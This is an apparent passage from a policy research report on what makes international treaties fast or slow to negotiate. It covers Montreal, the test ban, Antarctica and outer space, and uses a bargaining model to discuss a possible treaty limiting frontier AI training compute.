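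Chernobyl is the best evidence that a shock helps. The 1985 guidelines already defined a reportable event in nearly the same words as the convention, and governments made the definition binding within five months of the accident. The discovery of the ozone hole had a similar but slower effect. A shock was not enough to settle a real disagreement. The Cuban missile crisis revived the test ban talks, but the sides kept disagreeing about inspections for another nine months. The naval and landmine treaties did not follow a sudden shock. The naval treaty was driven by the cost of an arms race, and the landmine treaty by a long campaign.

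The number of countries negotiating explains less about speed than trade research would suggest. The test ban talks had three main parties both in the years they failed and in the ten days they succeeded, and three powers also failed to agree in Geneva in 1927. Sixty-two states finished the notification convention in under four weeks. The number of governments that can block the result probably matters more. In Washington, the agreement had to satisfy three powers, and in the ozone talks the main dispute was between the United States and the European Community. In Oslo, the voting rules prevented any single government from blocking the text.

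All five negotiations had a text or a detailed plan to work from, which saved a lot of time on definitions, reporting duties and procedure but did not settle the hardest article. In Geneva in December 1986, the delegates thought it pointless to edit the rest of the ozone draft until they had agreed on the control measures. UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987), dated two months before the Montreal conference, still left undecided whether countries would have eight or ten years to halve CFCs, and whether to cover halons, the chemicals in some fire extinguishers.

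The test ban is the best evidence that easy checking speeds up agreement. The same governments deadlocked as long as a ban needed inspectors and agreed within days once it did not. But easy checking was not enough on its own, because Moscow had turned down nearly the same offer in 1961. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, guessed that Khrushchev now wanted a treaty to isolate China, his rival for leadership of the communist world. The landmine ban was quick even though mines are small, cheap and easy to hide. Its supporters accepted weak checking, probably because few of them expected a neighbour's hidden mines to decide a war.

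Negotiators left out the hard part in all five cases, so this condition has the most consistent support. They mostly dropped an activity, such as underground testing, but the landmine negotiators kept a strict ban and went ahead without the strongest objectors. Leaving out the hard part was not enough to bring agreement in 1961, and it can leave a treaty with little in it. States signed the Vienna Convention easily, for example, but it set no limits on chemicals.

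### What speed costs

States keep most of their treaties, although other states rarely punish violations. Some scholars, among them Abram and Antonia Chayes, concluded that punishment matters little and that most breaches come from unclear texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, objected that governments choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that are easy to keep. They compared judging treaties by compliance to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

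Their measure is depth, the extent to which a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Their example is two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. Each gains if both comply, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies, and this temptation grows faster than the benefits as the cuts get deeper. The only deterrent is the threat that the other side will raise its tariffs again. In the example, the threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut. Even the threat of permanent high tariffs can deter cheating only on cuts of up to about 37 percent. Deeper cuts need some further punishment.

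Downs and colleagues found few deep arms treaties before the end of the Cold War. The SALT II agreement of 1979, for example, would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. They counted the Montreal Protocol as shallow too, citing economists who thought it mostly recorded cuts that producers were ready to make anyway. They noted that most of the reductions came before ratification, but this is weak evidence that the protocol was shallow, since companies that expected a treaty had a reason to cut early.

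Their argument is about compliance, but it bears on speed because negotiators have less to fight over when a treaty requires little. The notification convention, for example, made existing guidelines binding, imposed almost no burden until an accident happened, and now has 136 parties. The test ban ended most fallout, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground for three more decades.

The Washington treaty was negotiated quickly, and it was also deep, since it made the powers scrap ships they were already building. It was also the one that states broke most. Downs and colleagues report that two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. The Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which they also cite, was not a breach, because Japan began building it in 1937, after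 the treaty had expired. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the treaty let any party leave after about 14 years, with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in 1934.

Negotiating the landmine ban quickly meant accepting a narrow membership. The parties have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, so the treaty changed their behaviour. But the states with the largest arsenals still have not joined, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia.

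Defenders of shallow treaties reply that states can deepen them later, and the ozone agreements are their main example. In 1985 governments set no limits on CFCs. In Montreal in 1987 they accepted a 50 percent cut, and in London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs and extended the controls to more chemicals. In *Climate Change Negotiations*, Smith (2010), who led the American team in London, credits the success to the process that began in Montreal, not to the original agreement.

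The parties had to reassess the limits regularly, starting in 1990, and a panel of government and industry experts told them which substitutes were ready. A two-thirds majority representing at least half of the parties' consumption could tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound all parties. The 1987 cut also showed companies that a market for substitutes was coming, and several producers were already working on them. The threat of losing trade gave other countries a reason to join, and Reinstein says the parties never had to carry it out. This partly supports Downs and colleagues, since the treaty that deepened most also credibly threatened to punish countries that stayed out.

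The test ban shows how a quick, partial treaty can delay a fuller one. Kimball and Boese argue that by ending the most visible explosions it weakened public pressure for a complete ban, which states did not adopt until 1996. The 1963 treaty was also hard to extend, because any amendment needed the agreement of all three original parties. When a conference considered extending it to underground tests in January 1991, the United States announced that it would block the change, according to the State Department's account in *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. States have also not closed the gaps in the notification convention. The IAEA referred the proposals for a wider reporting duty to its board in 1986, and reporting weapons accidents is still voluntary.

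Researchers who propose AI treaties often cite the Montreal Protocol, but AI companies clearly have far more to lose from limits than CFC producers did. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) puts the CFC market of the time at about $10 billion and compares it with the $4 trillion stock market value of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. This exaggerates the gap because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company. CFC producers could also sell the substitutes, whereas a company that has to stop a training run has no obvious replacement product.

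Finke argues that ozone loss was slow enough for states to start with research and add limits later, but that AI develops too quickly for this. Finke therefore suggests that states limit training compute at the start and leave a new organisation to work out, within five years, the conditions for relaxing the limit. This would protect against a weak first treaty that states never strengthen. But it would also put the most contested question, the limit itself, into the first round of talks, whereas the ozone negotiators reached their first treaty by postponing limits.

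## Why would a legal gap speed or slow an agreement?

The quickest treaties left out whatever their negotiators could not settle. But governments start talks, and make concessions in them, only if they dislike what would happen without an agreement. A legal gap leaves every state free to do as it likes. Some governments find that alarming and others find it convenient, so a gap can either speed or slow an agreement.

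### What states get without a deal

A state's reversion point is what it gets if the talks produce no agreement. Lechner and Wüthrich call this the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a term from negotiation research. A state will sign only if the deal is better than its reversion point, and a state with a good reversion point can wait for better terms.

Existing rules usually set the reversion point, which is the outcome if talks fail. If the members of a trade agreement fail to revise it, for example, the old tariffs normally stay. In a legal gap, the reversion point is freedom for every government, because the Lotus principle lets states do whatever international law does not prohibit. A government that fears its rivals' freedom more than it values its own therefore has a reason to make concessions, while one that values its own freedom more is comfortable in the gap.

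### How a gap can speed agreement

The best-known argument for agreeing early comes from Oran Young, a political scientist who studied how states create regimes, the sets of rules and institutions that govern a subject such as whaling or the ozone layer. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) takes the idea of a "veil of uncertainty" from the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan. Behind this veil, negotiators find it hard to predict how particular rules will affect their own interests over time. They still know which country they represent, unlike people behind the philosopher John Rawls's more famous "veil of ignorance", who do not know their own place in society.

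Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger (1996), in *Interests, Power, Knowledge*, explain how uncertainty about outcomes could help states reach an agreement. States that don't know the possible outcomes can't bargain very precisely over shares, so they put more effort into finding arrangements that benefit everyone. They also know that rules are hard to change later, so each wants rules it could live with whether it ends up strong or weak. And since a deal usually needs everyone's consent, it has to look fair to all of them.

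Young and Gail Osherenko organised six case studies of environmental and resource problems in the Arctic to test this and related ideas. The evidence went against only two of their hypotheses, each in one case. But five of the six cases ended in a regime (all except Arctic haze, a form of air pollution), so the project could show little about why attempts fail.

Economists have found a similar effect in models of pollution treaties. *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2010) starts from a 1998 result by Na and Shin that the veil can help such treaties succeed. In Na and Shin's model, countries know how much they would gain together from cutting pollution, but not how the gain will be divided. Charles Kolstad argues that states should agree earlier if they expect to learn more later, although a single decision-maker in the same position might have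 reason to wait. Delay can do great harm, particularly if it leaves the states with a second-best agreement.

These results apply only partly to AI. Governments don't know how the benefits of a training limit would be divided, but that uncertainty can help only if they think there would be benefits, and they disagree about that. A government may also have no idea how AI will affect its economy in ten years, but it knows whether its companies are among the few that could reach a compute cap this year.

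Stephen Krasner, a political scientist who stressed the role of power, thought the main obstacle to agreement was the division of gains. Hasenclever and colleagues illustrate his view with a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the theatre and the other prefers dancing, so the only question is who gives way. Krasner argued that powerful states win such contests by deciding who may take part, by moving first, or by using threats and promises to change what the others stand to gain. Levy, Young and Zürn (1995), in *The Study of International Regimes*, reply that this view is misleading when a regime is still forming, because negotiators then have imperfect information about what each option would bring them. Their reply fits a dispute about AI's long-run effects better than one about this year's compute cap, where Krasner's account is the better fit.

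A gap also spares negotiators the work of undoing an old regime. Levy and colleagues report that regimes often outlast the conditions that produced them. The GATT trade rules, for instance, survived the relative decline of American economic power, and East-West arrangements on Baltic pollution and on trade between the two Germanies survived the worsening of relations after 1979. This persistence is good for stability, but anyone who wants to replace an old regime must win over the states that benefit from it. A treaty on the size of training runs would avoid this obstacle, because no state has existing treaty privileges to defend there.

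Fear of a rival's precedent can also push states towards a treaty. State practice can become customary law, so a government that has fallen behind may want a rule agreed before its rival's practice sets one. Governments had this worry about territory in Antarctica and in space before treaties covered either. The same possibility can make the leading state less willing to negotiate, since it may expect to set the rule by acting first.

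### How a gap can slow agreement

Where there is a legal gap, states are free to act, which usually suits whoever is ahead. Political scientists call a situation a suasion game when one side does well without cooperation and the others must win it over. Michael Zürn ranked four kinds of bargaining situation by how likely they were to produce a regime, and put suasion games last. He put assurance games first, in which everyone wants to cooperate and only needs to know that the others will too.

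States can sometimes escape a suasion game by linking it to another issue. Early in the Cold War, the United States wanted its allies to stop selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. At first the embargo depended almost entirely on the United States withholding its own exports, so the allies could safely stay out. According to Hasenclever and colleagues, Washington got their cooperation by credibly linking it to Marshall Plan aid. The link left the allies worse off if they didn't agree. A government that wanted the United States or China to accept limits on AI training would need something of comparable weight to offer or withhold.

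Companies also tend to grow more comfortable with a legal gap as they invest. The longer the gap lasts, the more they spend on the assumption that it will continue. Each new data centre gives its owners, lenders and host region a reason to oppose a limit on training. Spending also weakens the veil of uncertainty by revealing who would lose from a limit.

Where there is a legal gap, negotiators must also write provisions they could otherwise copy. Lechner and Wüthrich studied 198 trade negotiations and found that countries were more likely to open talks with partners whose earlier agreements contained the same provisions as their own. Once talks had begun, differences between the two sides' earlier agreements did not make them longer. A lack of shared law may therefore hinder agreements mainly by discouraging countries from opening talks, an effect that studies of negotiation length cannot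 detect. Negotiators of an AI treaty do have one shared starting point, because the EU's law and President Biden's revoked order both measure training compute in the same unit, although their thresholds differ tenfold.

Lacking inspectors to check compliance is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than lacking legal definitions. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that states that expect cheating to go undetected have no reason to bargain seriously. They may discuss how to make checking possible, sign vague commitments for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. This could explain why soft law often appears first in a new field. Studies of serious negotiations will therefore understate the problem of checking, because they leave out the cases where it was insoluble and serious negotiations never began.

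### Why states fight longer over a lasting deal

Before Fearon, many theorists thought that repeated dealings made cooperation easier. A state that cheats can expect its partners to retaliate, so the more it cares about the future, the less likely it is to cheat. Fearon agreed that this helps states enforce a deal, but pointed out that they must first choose one. There are nearly always several treaties that all sides would prefer to none, and the sides disagree about which is best.

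The more states care about the future, the more reason each has to hold out for better terms. If a treaty will last for decades, slightly better terms matter much more than a year's delay. Fearon contrasts border disputes, such as the one between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands, with joint action by central banks to steady a currency. States expect a border to be permanent and may argue about it for generations, while central banks need their deal for only a short time and usually reach one quickly.

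Global trade talks show the same pattern. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies, and they let several deadlines pass. Fearon argues that they held out because both expected to be bound by whatever they signed. He called this evidence preliminary, because how much leaders care about the future is hard to measure and border disputes differ from currency deals in many other ways.

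When more than two states are negotiating, one that holds out risks being left behind. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the 1980s talks on the Single European Act, suggesting that they might form their own free trade area. The threat works only against states that the others can do without. Neither the United States nor China has much to fear from exclusion, since a treaty on frontier training needs both.

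### A worked example

The example below uses Fearon's bargaining model, a war of attrition in which two sides hold out until one gives way. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates about AI.

States A and B each want a treaty, but on different terms. The state that gets its preferred terms receives W = 5 a year and the other receives L = 1. Until one concedes, each receives its reversion point, s a year, under the legal gap. Both discount the future at r = 0.1 a year, so an income of 1 a year for ever is worth 1/r = 10 today.

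Suppose that A considers holding out for one more short period, dt. Waiting costs A the difference between the worse treaty and the gap, which is (L − s)dt. In return, B might concede during that time. If B concedes at a rate λ, the chance is λdt, and A's prize for winning is the value of the better terms for ever, (W − L)/r. If the expected prize were greater than the cost, A would never concede. If it were smaller, A would concede immediately. A drawn-out contest can happen only if the two are equal:

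λ(W − L)/r = L − s, which gives λ = r(L − s)/(W − L).

The same reasoning applies to B. Since either state may concede, a deal arrives at the rate 2λ, and the expected delay is 1/(2λ). If the gap gives each state nothing (s = 0), the prize is 4/0.1 = 40 and each state loses 1 a year by waiting. Each then concedes at a rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and the expected delay is 20 years.

| Value of the gap to A (per year) | Value of the gap to B (per year) | Concessions | Expected delay | Terms |
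|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4 | Each at 12.5% a year | 4 years | Either side's |
| 0 | 0 | Each at 2.5% a year | 20 years | Either side's |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Each at 1.25% a year | 40 years | Either side's |
| 1 or more | 1 or more | Neither concedes | No end | No treaty |
| Between 1 and 5 | Below 1 | B concedes at once | None | A's |

The delay is long when the gap is only mildly unpleasant. If the gap hurts both states badly, they settle in about four years. If it gives each state at least as much as the worse treaty would, neither will ever accept that treaty. In Fearon's own model, the lack of a deal always leaves states worse off, so the rows with a positive s go beyond it. As he described, states that care more about the future take longer to agree. If the discount rate r falls to 0.05, every expected delay doubles.

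Holding out is also wasteful. On the first day, each state is indifferent between holding out and conceding, so on average it gets no more than it would by conceding then, which is L/r = 10. Tossing a coin for the better terms at the start would have given each an expected payoff of 30. The delays in the table assume that neither state concedes at the very start. The model has other solutions in which one of them might, which shortens the average wait.

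Agreement can be quick when the extra gain from better terms is small compared with the harm from having no treaty. In one of Fearon's examples, the better terms add a fifth to what a state gains from any deal, and the discount rate is 10 percent. The two sides then agree within a year about 63 percent of the time.

The last row of the table shows what happens if only one state benefits from the gap. Suppose the gap is worth 2 a year to A and nothing to B. A would rather stay in the gap than accept 1, so it will never concede. B knows this and concedes at once, because 1 is better than nothing. They reach a treaty quickly, but A gets 5 and B gets 1. If the gap were worth more than 5 to A, there would be no treaty.

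A legal gap therefore speeds agreement when it hurts every state whose consent matters, or hurts one of them enough that it accepts the other's terms. It slows agreement when those states find it tolerable. Whether a gap helps or hinders depends on how it affects each state, because the same gap can harm one and benefit another.

When both states dislike the gap but one dislikes it more, the model oddly predicts that the state that dislikes it less will concede faster. This happens because each state's rate of concession has to keep the *other* state indifferent between conceding and holding out. Fearon's second version, in which each state knows how much delay hurts it but not how much it hurts its opponent, removes this oddity. In that version, the state that suffers less holds out longer and is more likely to win, because its delay convinces the other that it can bear to wait.

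American policy in the 1950s followed similar reasoning. In June 1955 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He thought the United States should not give up this advantage for little in return. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out for better terms, but another scholar, Matthew Evangelista, concluded that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could have reached with Moscow. In the example's terms, Fearon thinks the gap was worth less than 5 to Washington, and Evangelista thinks it was worth more.

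Washington is currently reluctant to limit its own AI industry by treaty. It might sign if the terms were good enough, or it might reject any terms. If better terms could persuade it, a rival could offer concessions. Otherwise, the rival could influence its decision only by changing what Washington gets without a treaty.

### What the model leaves out

The example allows only two treaties, so it rules out compromise. If the gap is worth 2 a year to both states, neither will accept a treaty worth 1, but both would accept a middle treaty worth 3 to each. Fearon acknowledges that when bargainers can offer any division and know each other's interests, the standard models predict immediate agreement. Delay can occur when they hide how much they need a deal. He also suggests that leaders often have few offers available, because they must win over ministries and interest groups at home for each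 new one.

The example also assumes that both states keep the treaty. In Fearon's full model, a state can cheat for some time before the other notices, after which both return to the gap for good. Suppose cheating is worth 6 a year until the other state detects it, and the gap is worth nothing. The state with the worse terms will then keep the treaty only if its partner can detect cheating within about 22 months. If the gap is worth 0.5 a year, the limit drops to about 11 months, because returning to the gap is a milder punishment. With an even split of 3 each and a gap worth nothing, the limit is almost seven years. A lopsided treaty that one side accepts quickly may therefore be harder to keep.

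The threat of ending the treaty and returning to the legal gap may also be too weak to prevent cheating on AI. A developer could finish a secret training run in months, and ending the treaty afterwards would not remove the model. Fearon notes a similar problem in civil wars, where a faction that breaks a power-sharing deal and takes over the state can leave its opponents unable to retaliate. If a government feared that a rival could gain a lasting military advantage from a secret AI project, the prospect of retaliating later would reassure it very little. Inspections would help, but they raise suspicions of spying. When Harriman assured Khrushchev that inspectors would not spy, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a mouse in a room with cheese.

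The example also treats each state as a single person. Young (1989), in *The Arctic in World Affairs*, describes the talks to set up an international committee for Arctic science, which everyone involved wanted. The Soviet Union tried to host the founding meeting and the United States tried to prevent it, so the meeting seemed likely to go to Canada. Inside Canada, the foreign ministry succeeded in taking the lead in the negotiations. The participants disagreed about whether the committee should be purely scientific and open to researchers from every country, or partly governmental with a special role for the Arctic states. If a research committee caused this much manoeuvring, a limit on the most valuable technology of the day would probably cause more, both between governments and inside them.

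The example holds s constant, but technology would change it. An AI accident that hurt several countries would lower s and bring concessions closer, while profitable investment would raise it and delay them. If each state went from losing 4 a year under the gap to gaining 0.5, the rate at which they conceded would fall to a tenth of its earlier level. Expectations matter too. A government that expects its AI industry to catch up soon has a reason to put off talks until its bargaining position improves, and a leading state that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to seek a treaty while it can still get good terms.

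## What happened in Antarctica and outer space, where treaties came early?

In the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union began working in two places with few settled rules, Antarctica and outer space. Within ten years they had signed treaties that still govern both. The final talks were short, but they followed years of failed proposals or unregulated practice.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty |
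|---|---|---|
| Starting point | US approach to Britain, January 1948 | Launch of Sputnik, October 1957 |
| Final talks opened | 15 October 1959 | July 1966 |
| Signature | 1 December 1959 | 27 January 1967 |
| Entry into force | 23 June 1961 | 10 October 1967 |
| Starting point to signature | Almost 12 years | Just over 9 years |
| Final talks to signature | Under 7 weeks | About 6 months |

### Seven claims in Antarctica

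Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom claimed parts of Antarctica. The British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped on the Antarctic Peninsula. States disagreed about how the general rules on acquiring territory applied to a continent with no inhabitants.

*History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (Reynolds, 1963) traces the American position to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes held that discovering land gave no valid claim unless people then settled it. The United States recognised no other country's claim and made none itself, but reserved the right to make one. The Soviet Union took much the same position, and insisted on a part in any agreement on Antarctica because a Russian expedition had reached the area in 1820.

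The gap caused several clashes. In 1947 Britain asked Argentina and Chile to take their dispute to the International Court, and when they refused, it sent two warships. In 1952 Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land. The following year the British tore down an Argentine hut and a Chilean one beside their airstrip on Deception Island.

American diplomats first tried to settle who owned Antarctica. In 1948 they proposed that the United States add a claim to the seven existing ones and that the eight states govern the continent together. Britain had already replied to an earlier approach that it would join no arrangement until states had settled the claims. Chile instead suggested a standstill, in which claimants would set the question aside for five to ten years and let one another's scientists travel freely. American officials redrafted this plan repeatedly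 until 1955, without result. The legal gap therefore lasted at least a decade, during which shots were fired, before it led to serious talks.

By 1958 the Soviet Union had set up five bases in Antarctica, all in the sector that Australia claimed. Scientists from about 67 countries were also cooperating in the International Geophysical Year, a programme of observations that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Its planners had spread the Antarctic stations evenly across the continent, regardless of territorial claims. Governments now had to decide what would happen when the programme ended.

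### Why Washington did not claim first

Many American officials wanted to stake a claim before Moscow did. Admiral Burke, the head of the navy, worried that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). A National Security Council record on the website of ICAAD, an advocacy group, shows that Dulles, the secretary of state, had also initially favoured wide American claims and excluding the Soviet Union.

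CIA analysts judged in *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) that Moscow would probably stay away from a conference if the United States had claimed territory and the Soviet Union had not. If neither had made a claim, they expected Moscow to attend. They also thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to claim land, because without a claim its scientists could work anywhere. By making no claim, the United States kept the two strongest powers in the same legal position, and neither had to ask the other to give anything up.

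On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the seven countries with territorial claims in Antarctica, along with Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union, to negotiate a treaty. It reserved all its rights, including the right to make a claim, and proposed to freeze the legal position for as long as the treaty lasted. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, presented the plan as a way to continue the scientists' cooperation after December.

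About sixty preparatory meetings followed in Washington. Reynolds calls them often tedious and difficult, partly because governments were slow to send instructions. The American negotiator, Paul Daniels, also met Soviet diplomats privately. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959) describes a lunch at which the Soviet ambassador seemed impressed by how similar the two countries' positions on claims were. Two days later the twelve governments agreed to hold the conference in October. By the end of that week Daniels thought Washington and Moscow still disagreed only about who could join later and how to settle disputes.

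Shortly before the conference opened, The Press (1959), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that no draft treaty existed and that the sessions would last two to three weeks. The delegates did have draft articles from the preparatory talks, but the conference took more than twice as long as expected, partly because of territorial claims. According to Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, France proposed on the second day to drop the clause that protected states which did not recognise others' claims. The Americans replied that they would accept protection for claimants only if the treaty also protected states like their own, and the clause stayed in.

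American negotiators had orders not to sign without the seven claimants and the Soviet Union, according to the State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*. In practice, at least nine states could therefore block the treaty. It still took only 19 months from invitation to signature, compared with Guest's average of 2.9 years for multilateral agreements, but almost 12 years from the first American approach in 1948.

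### How the freeze worked

Under Article IV of the treaty, a state that signs does not give up a territorial claim or any grounds it may have for one, and does not change its position on other states' claims. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim to sovereignty, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one. The National Archives of Australia's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) gives the article in full.

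The first part let governments that disagreed about ownership sign the same text. Britain and Chile could each still believe they owned the same stretch of the peninsula, and the United States could believe that neither did.

The second part removed the legal incentive to race to build bases. Before the treaty, Australia had cause to worry about the Soviet bases in its sector, because a long occupation without protest might have become grounds for Soviet title. Under Article IV, the bases could not count towards a claim even if the dispute reopened, so Australia could tolerate them and the Soviet Union would gain no legal advantage by building more.

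This also explains why Chile's similar proposal had failed. Chile's plan required the claimants to recognise one another's claims and the United States to make one, and it did not give the Soviet Union an equal place. The 1959 version did not require any state to recognise a claim, and it had no end date. Many people, including Daniels, later wrote that the treaty would run for 30 years, but Beck, in *Fifty years on*, points out that after 30 years the parties only gained the right to call a review conference. A short standstill would probably have encouraged states to prepare for its end.

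With ownership set aside, the twelve governments agreed to ban military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and to guarantee freedom of research. They also agreed that each of them may send observers to any station at any time and may inspect from the air. Soviet leaders were then refusing much weaker inspections in the test ban talks, yet the ambassador foresaw no major difficulty with the Antarctic ones. The Soviet bases in Antarctica were not on Soviet soil, and American intelligence had no evidence of military activity at them.

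The legal gap sped up the Antarctic Treaty, mainly because it frightened the states involved. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, named "fear of chaos" over claims as a principal cause. Heap thought the parties gained little from the treaty and signed because of what they might lose without it. The outcome they faced without a deal was getting worse. Beck adds that timing helped, since relations between the superpowers had thawed after Khrushchev's visit to the United States in September 1959. Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the thaw ended.

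The states also had little to give up. The CIA's analysts did not expect economic interests to matter much, because minerals in Antarctica would be hard to reach and extract. The treaty has no rules on mining. Governments negotiated mining rules in the 1980s, but the convention never entered into force, and in 1991 they banned mining instead.

A freeze of this kind would do less for AI. Antarctic claimants kept everything they had, whereas a limit on training would immediately take something valuable from the leading states. Inspectors would also have to enter data centres on those states' own territory. Governments could still borrow the first part of Article IV, for example by accepting inspections without conceding that existing law had required them.

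### Sputnik passes overhead

Air law was fairly clear when the space age began. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, each state controls the airspace above its territory, and pilotless aircraft need permission to cross it. But the convention sets no upper limit on airspace. Lyon's *Space Vehicles, Satellites, and the Law* lists some of the limits lawyers proposed. One would have ended full sovereignty at about 30 miles, the greatest height at which aircraft could fly. Another would have extended it some 161,000 miles, to the point where the Sun's gravity balances the Earth's.

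This uncertainty mattered to President Eisenhower, who wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch a scientific satellite for the International Geophysical Year. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal* argues that Eisenhower meant to establish "freedom of space", so that spy satellites could circle the Earth as freely as warships sail the open sea. A US Army team could have put a satellite into orbit in January 1957, but Eisenhower forbade it, partly to preserve the appearance of scientific cooperation. Historians still debate how much overflight influenced the original decision to build a satellite.

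The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Four days later Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. On 10 October Quarles made the same point to the National Security Council (1957), saying that one aim of the American programme had been to establish that space was international, and that the Soviet satellite had now crossed practically every country without a protest.

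Governments had different reasons to keep quiet. The United States wanted the precedent, and the Soviet Union had set it. Most other states could do nothing about an object in orbit. A month earlier, the British air lawyer Shawcross had argued in a letter to *The Times* that a country could not detect a rocket at such heights, let alone intercept it.

On 6 November 1957 Pépin, who directed McGill University's institute of air law, told Canadian colleagues in *Legal Problems Created by the Sputnik* that no treaty or custom forbade the launch, since a satellite was not an aircraft and travelled outside the atmosphere. He added that the Soviet Union had announced its plans in advance and nobody had objected, which he said amounted to tacit consent. An American lawyer, Andrew Haley, had devised the tacit consent argument to defend the planned American satellite against a Soviet protest.

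After launching Sputnik, the Soviet Union could hardly object to American satellites in orbit. It protested furiously about the U-2 in 1960 because the plane had flown through Soviet airspace. But when Lyon wrote in the early 1960s, no government had publicly objected to a satellite passing overhead. Lyon cautioned that the Soviet Union might have stayed silent because it agreed or because it preferred not to voice its objections. In 1962 it proposed that the UN condemn spying from orbit, but it dropped the demand in 1963, by which time it had its own photographic satellites. The right to pass overhead was therefore secure within a few years, but the right to take pictures came only once both powers wanted it.

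### From "legal vacuum" to treaty

Many lawyers were alarmed at how little law applied in space. Beebe (1999), in *Law's Empire and the Final Frontier*, describes a surge of articles after Sputnik that often used the phrase "legal vacuum". Nicholas Katzenbach, later the US attorney general, joked in 1958 that lawyers had already explored the Moon and Mars while "the scientists are barely off the ground". Beebe interprets much of the alarm as lawyers defending their profession's standing against scientists. Lawyers' talk of a legal vacuum is therefore weak evidence that governments felt any urgency.

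Governments moved more slowly than the lawyers wanted. Koroma (2011) recounts in *The Development of International Law and the Peaceful Uses for Outer Space* that the UN set up a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space in 1958 and made it permanent a year later. The committee prepared General Assembly resolutions in 1961 and 1963. The second contained a Declaration of Legal Principles, under which the UN Charter applies in space, no state may claim sovereignty over space or the Moon, and states must help astronauts in distress.

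The Declaration was soft law, but states treated it as more than advice. *Outer Space Law* (2013), a book chapter, quotes Manfred Lachs, a judge on the International Court, who found it "difficult to regard the 1963 Declaration as a mere recommendation". Some lawyers went further and called its principles "instant" customary law. Whatever its status, it gave negotiators agreed wording for most of what they later put into the treaty.

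In 1966 both superpowers submitted drafts of a space treaty. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of outer space, and the final treaty adopted the wider scope. Talks began in July, the General Assembly endorsed the text in December, and states began signing on 27 January 1967. The treaty lets all states explore and use space, confirming the right of overflight, and bars them from claiming any part of it. It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon.

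The superpowers gave up little that they wanted. Some delegations wanted to ban all military uses of space, and Koroma reports that both superpowers refused. They kept their spy satellites and their long-range missiles, which pass through space in flight. States still disagree about whether the word "peaceful" in the treaty rules out all military activity or only aggression, and about the height at which space begins. By the measure of Downs and colleagues, the treaty was fairly shallow.

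The legal gap helped in two ways. On overflight, it let the two powers act first and find that they wanted the same rule, which left little to negotiate. On territory, the veil of uncertainty probably mattered more. Beebe notes that the space powers had trouble predicting their own interests. In 1966 neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first, so a ban on claims protected each of them in case the other did.

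Overflight is an awkward precedent for AI limits. States' silence led to a rule permitting overflight, and this worked because both leading powers wanted to do it. If the same process applied to frontier training, it would tend to confirm the freedom to train.

### Who owns what a miner digs up?

The 1967 treaty bars states from appropriating the Moon, but it has no rule on whether a company owns the ice or metal it extracts there. Nobody could mine in space at the time, so the negotiators lost nothing by leaving this out.

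States tried to fill the gap with the Moon Agreement of 1979, which declares the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international regime to govern mining once it is about to become feasible. *Beyond National Jurisdiction*, a guide from the American Society of International Law, attributes the small number of parties to the common heritage phrase, and none of the major space powers joined. Koroma counted thirteen ratifications in 2011, compared with 100 for the 1967 Outer Space Treaty.

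National lawmakers then acted on their own. In 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own, use and sell resources they obtain in space, while stating that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017, the United Arab Emirates in 2019 and Japan in 2021. Supporters compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where nobody owns the water but a crew owns its catch. Opponents answer that a state cannot grant rights over something it is not allowed to appropriate.

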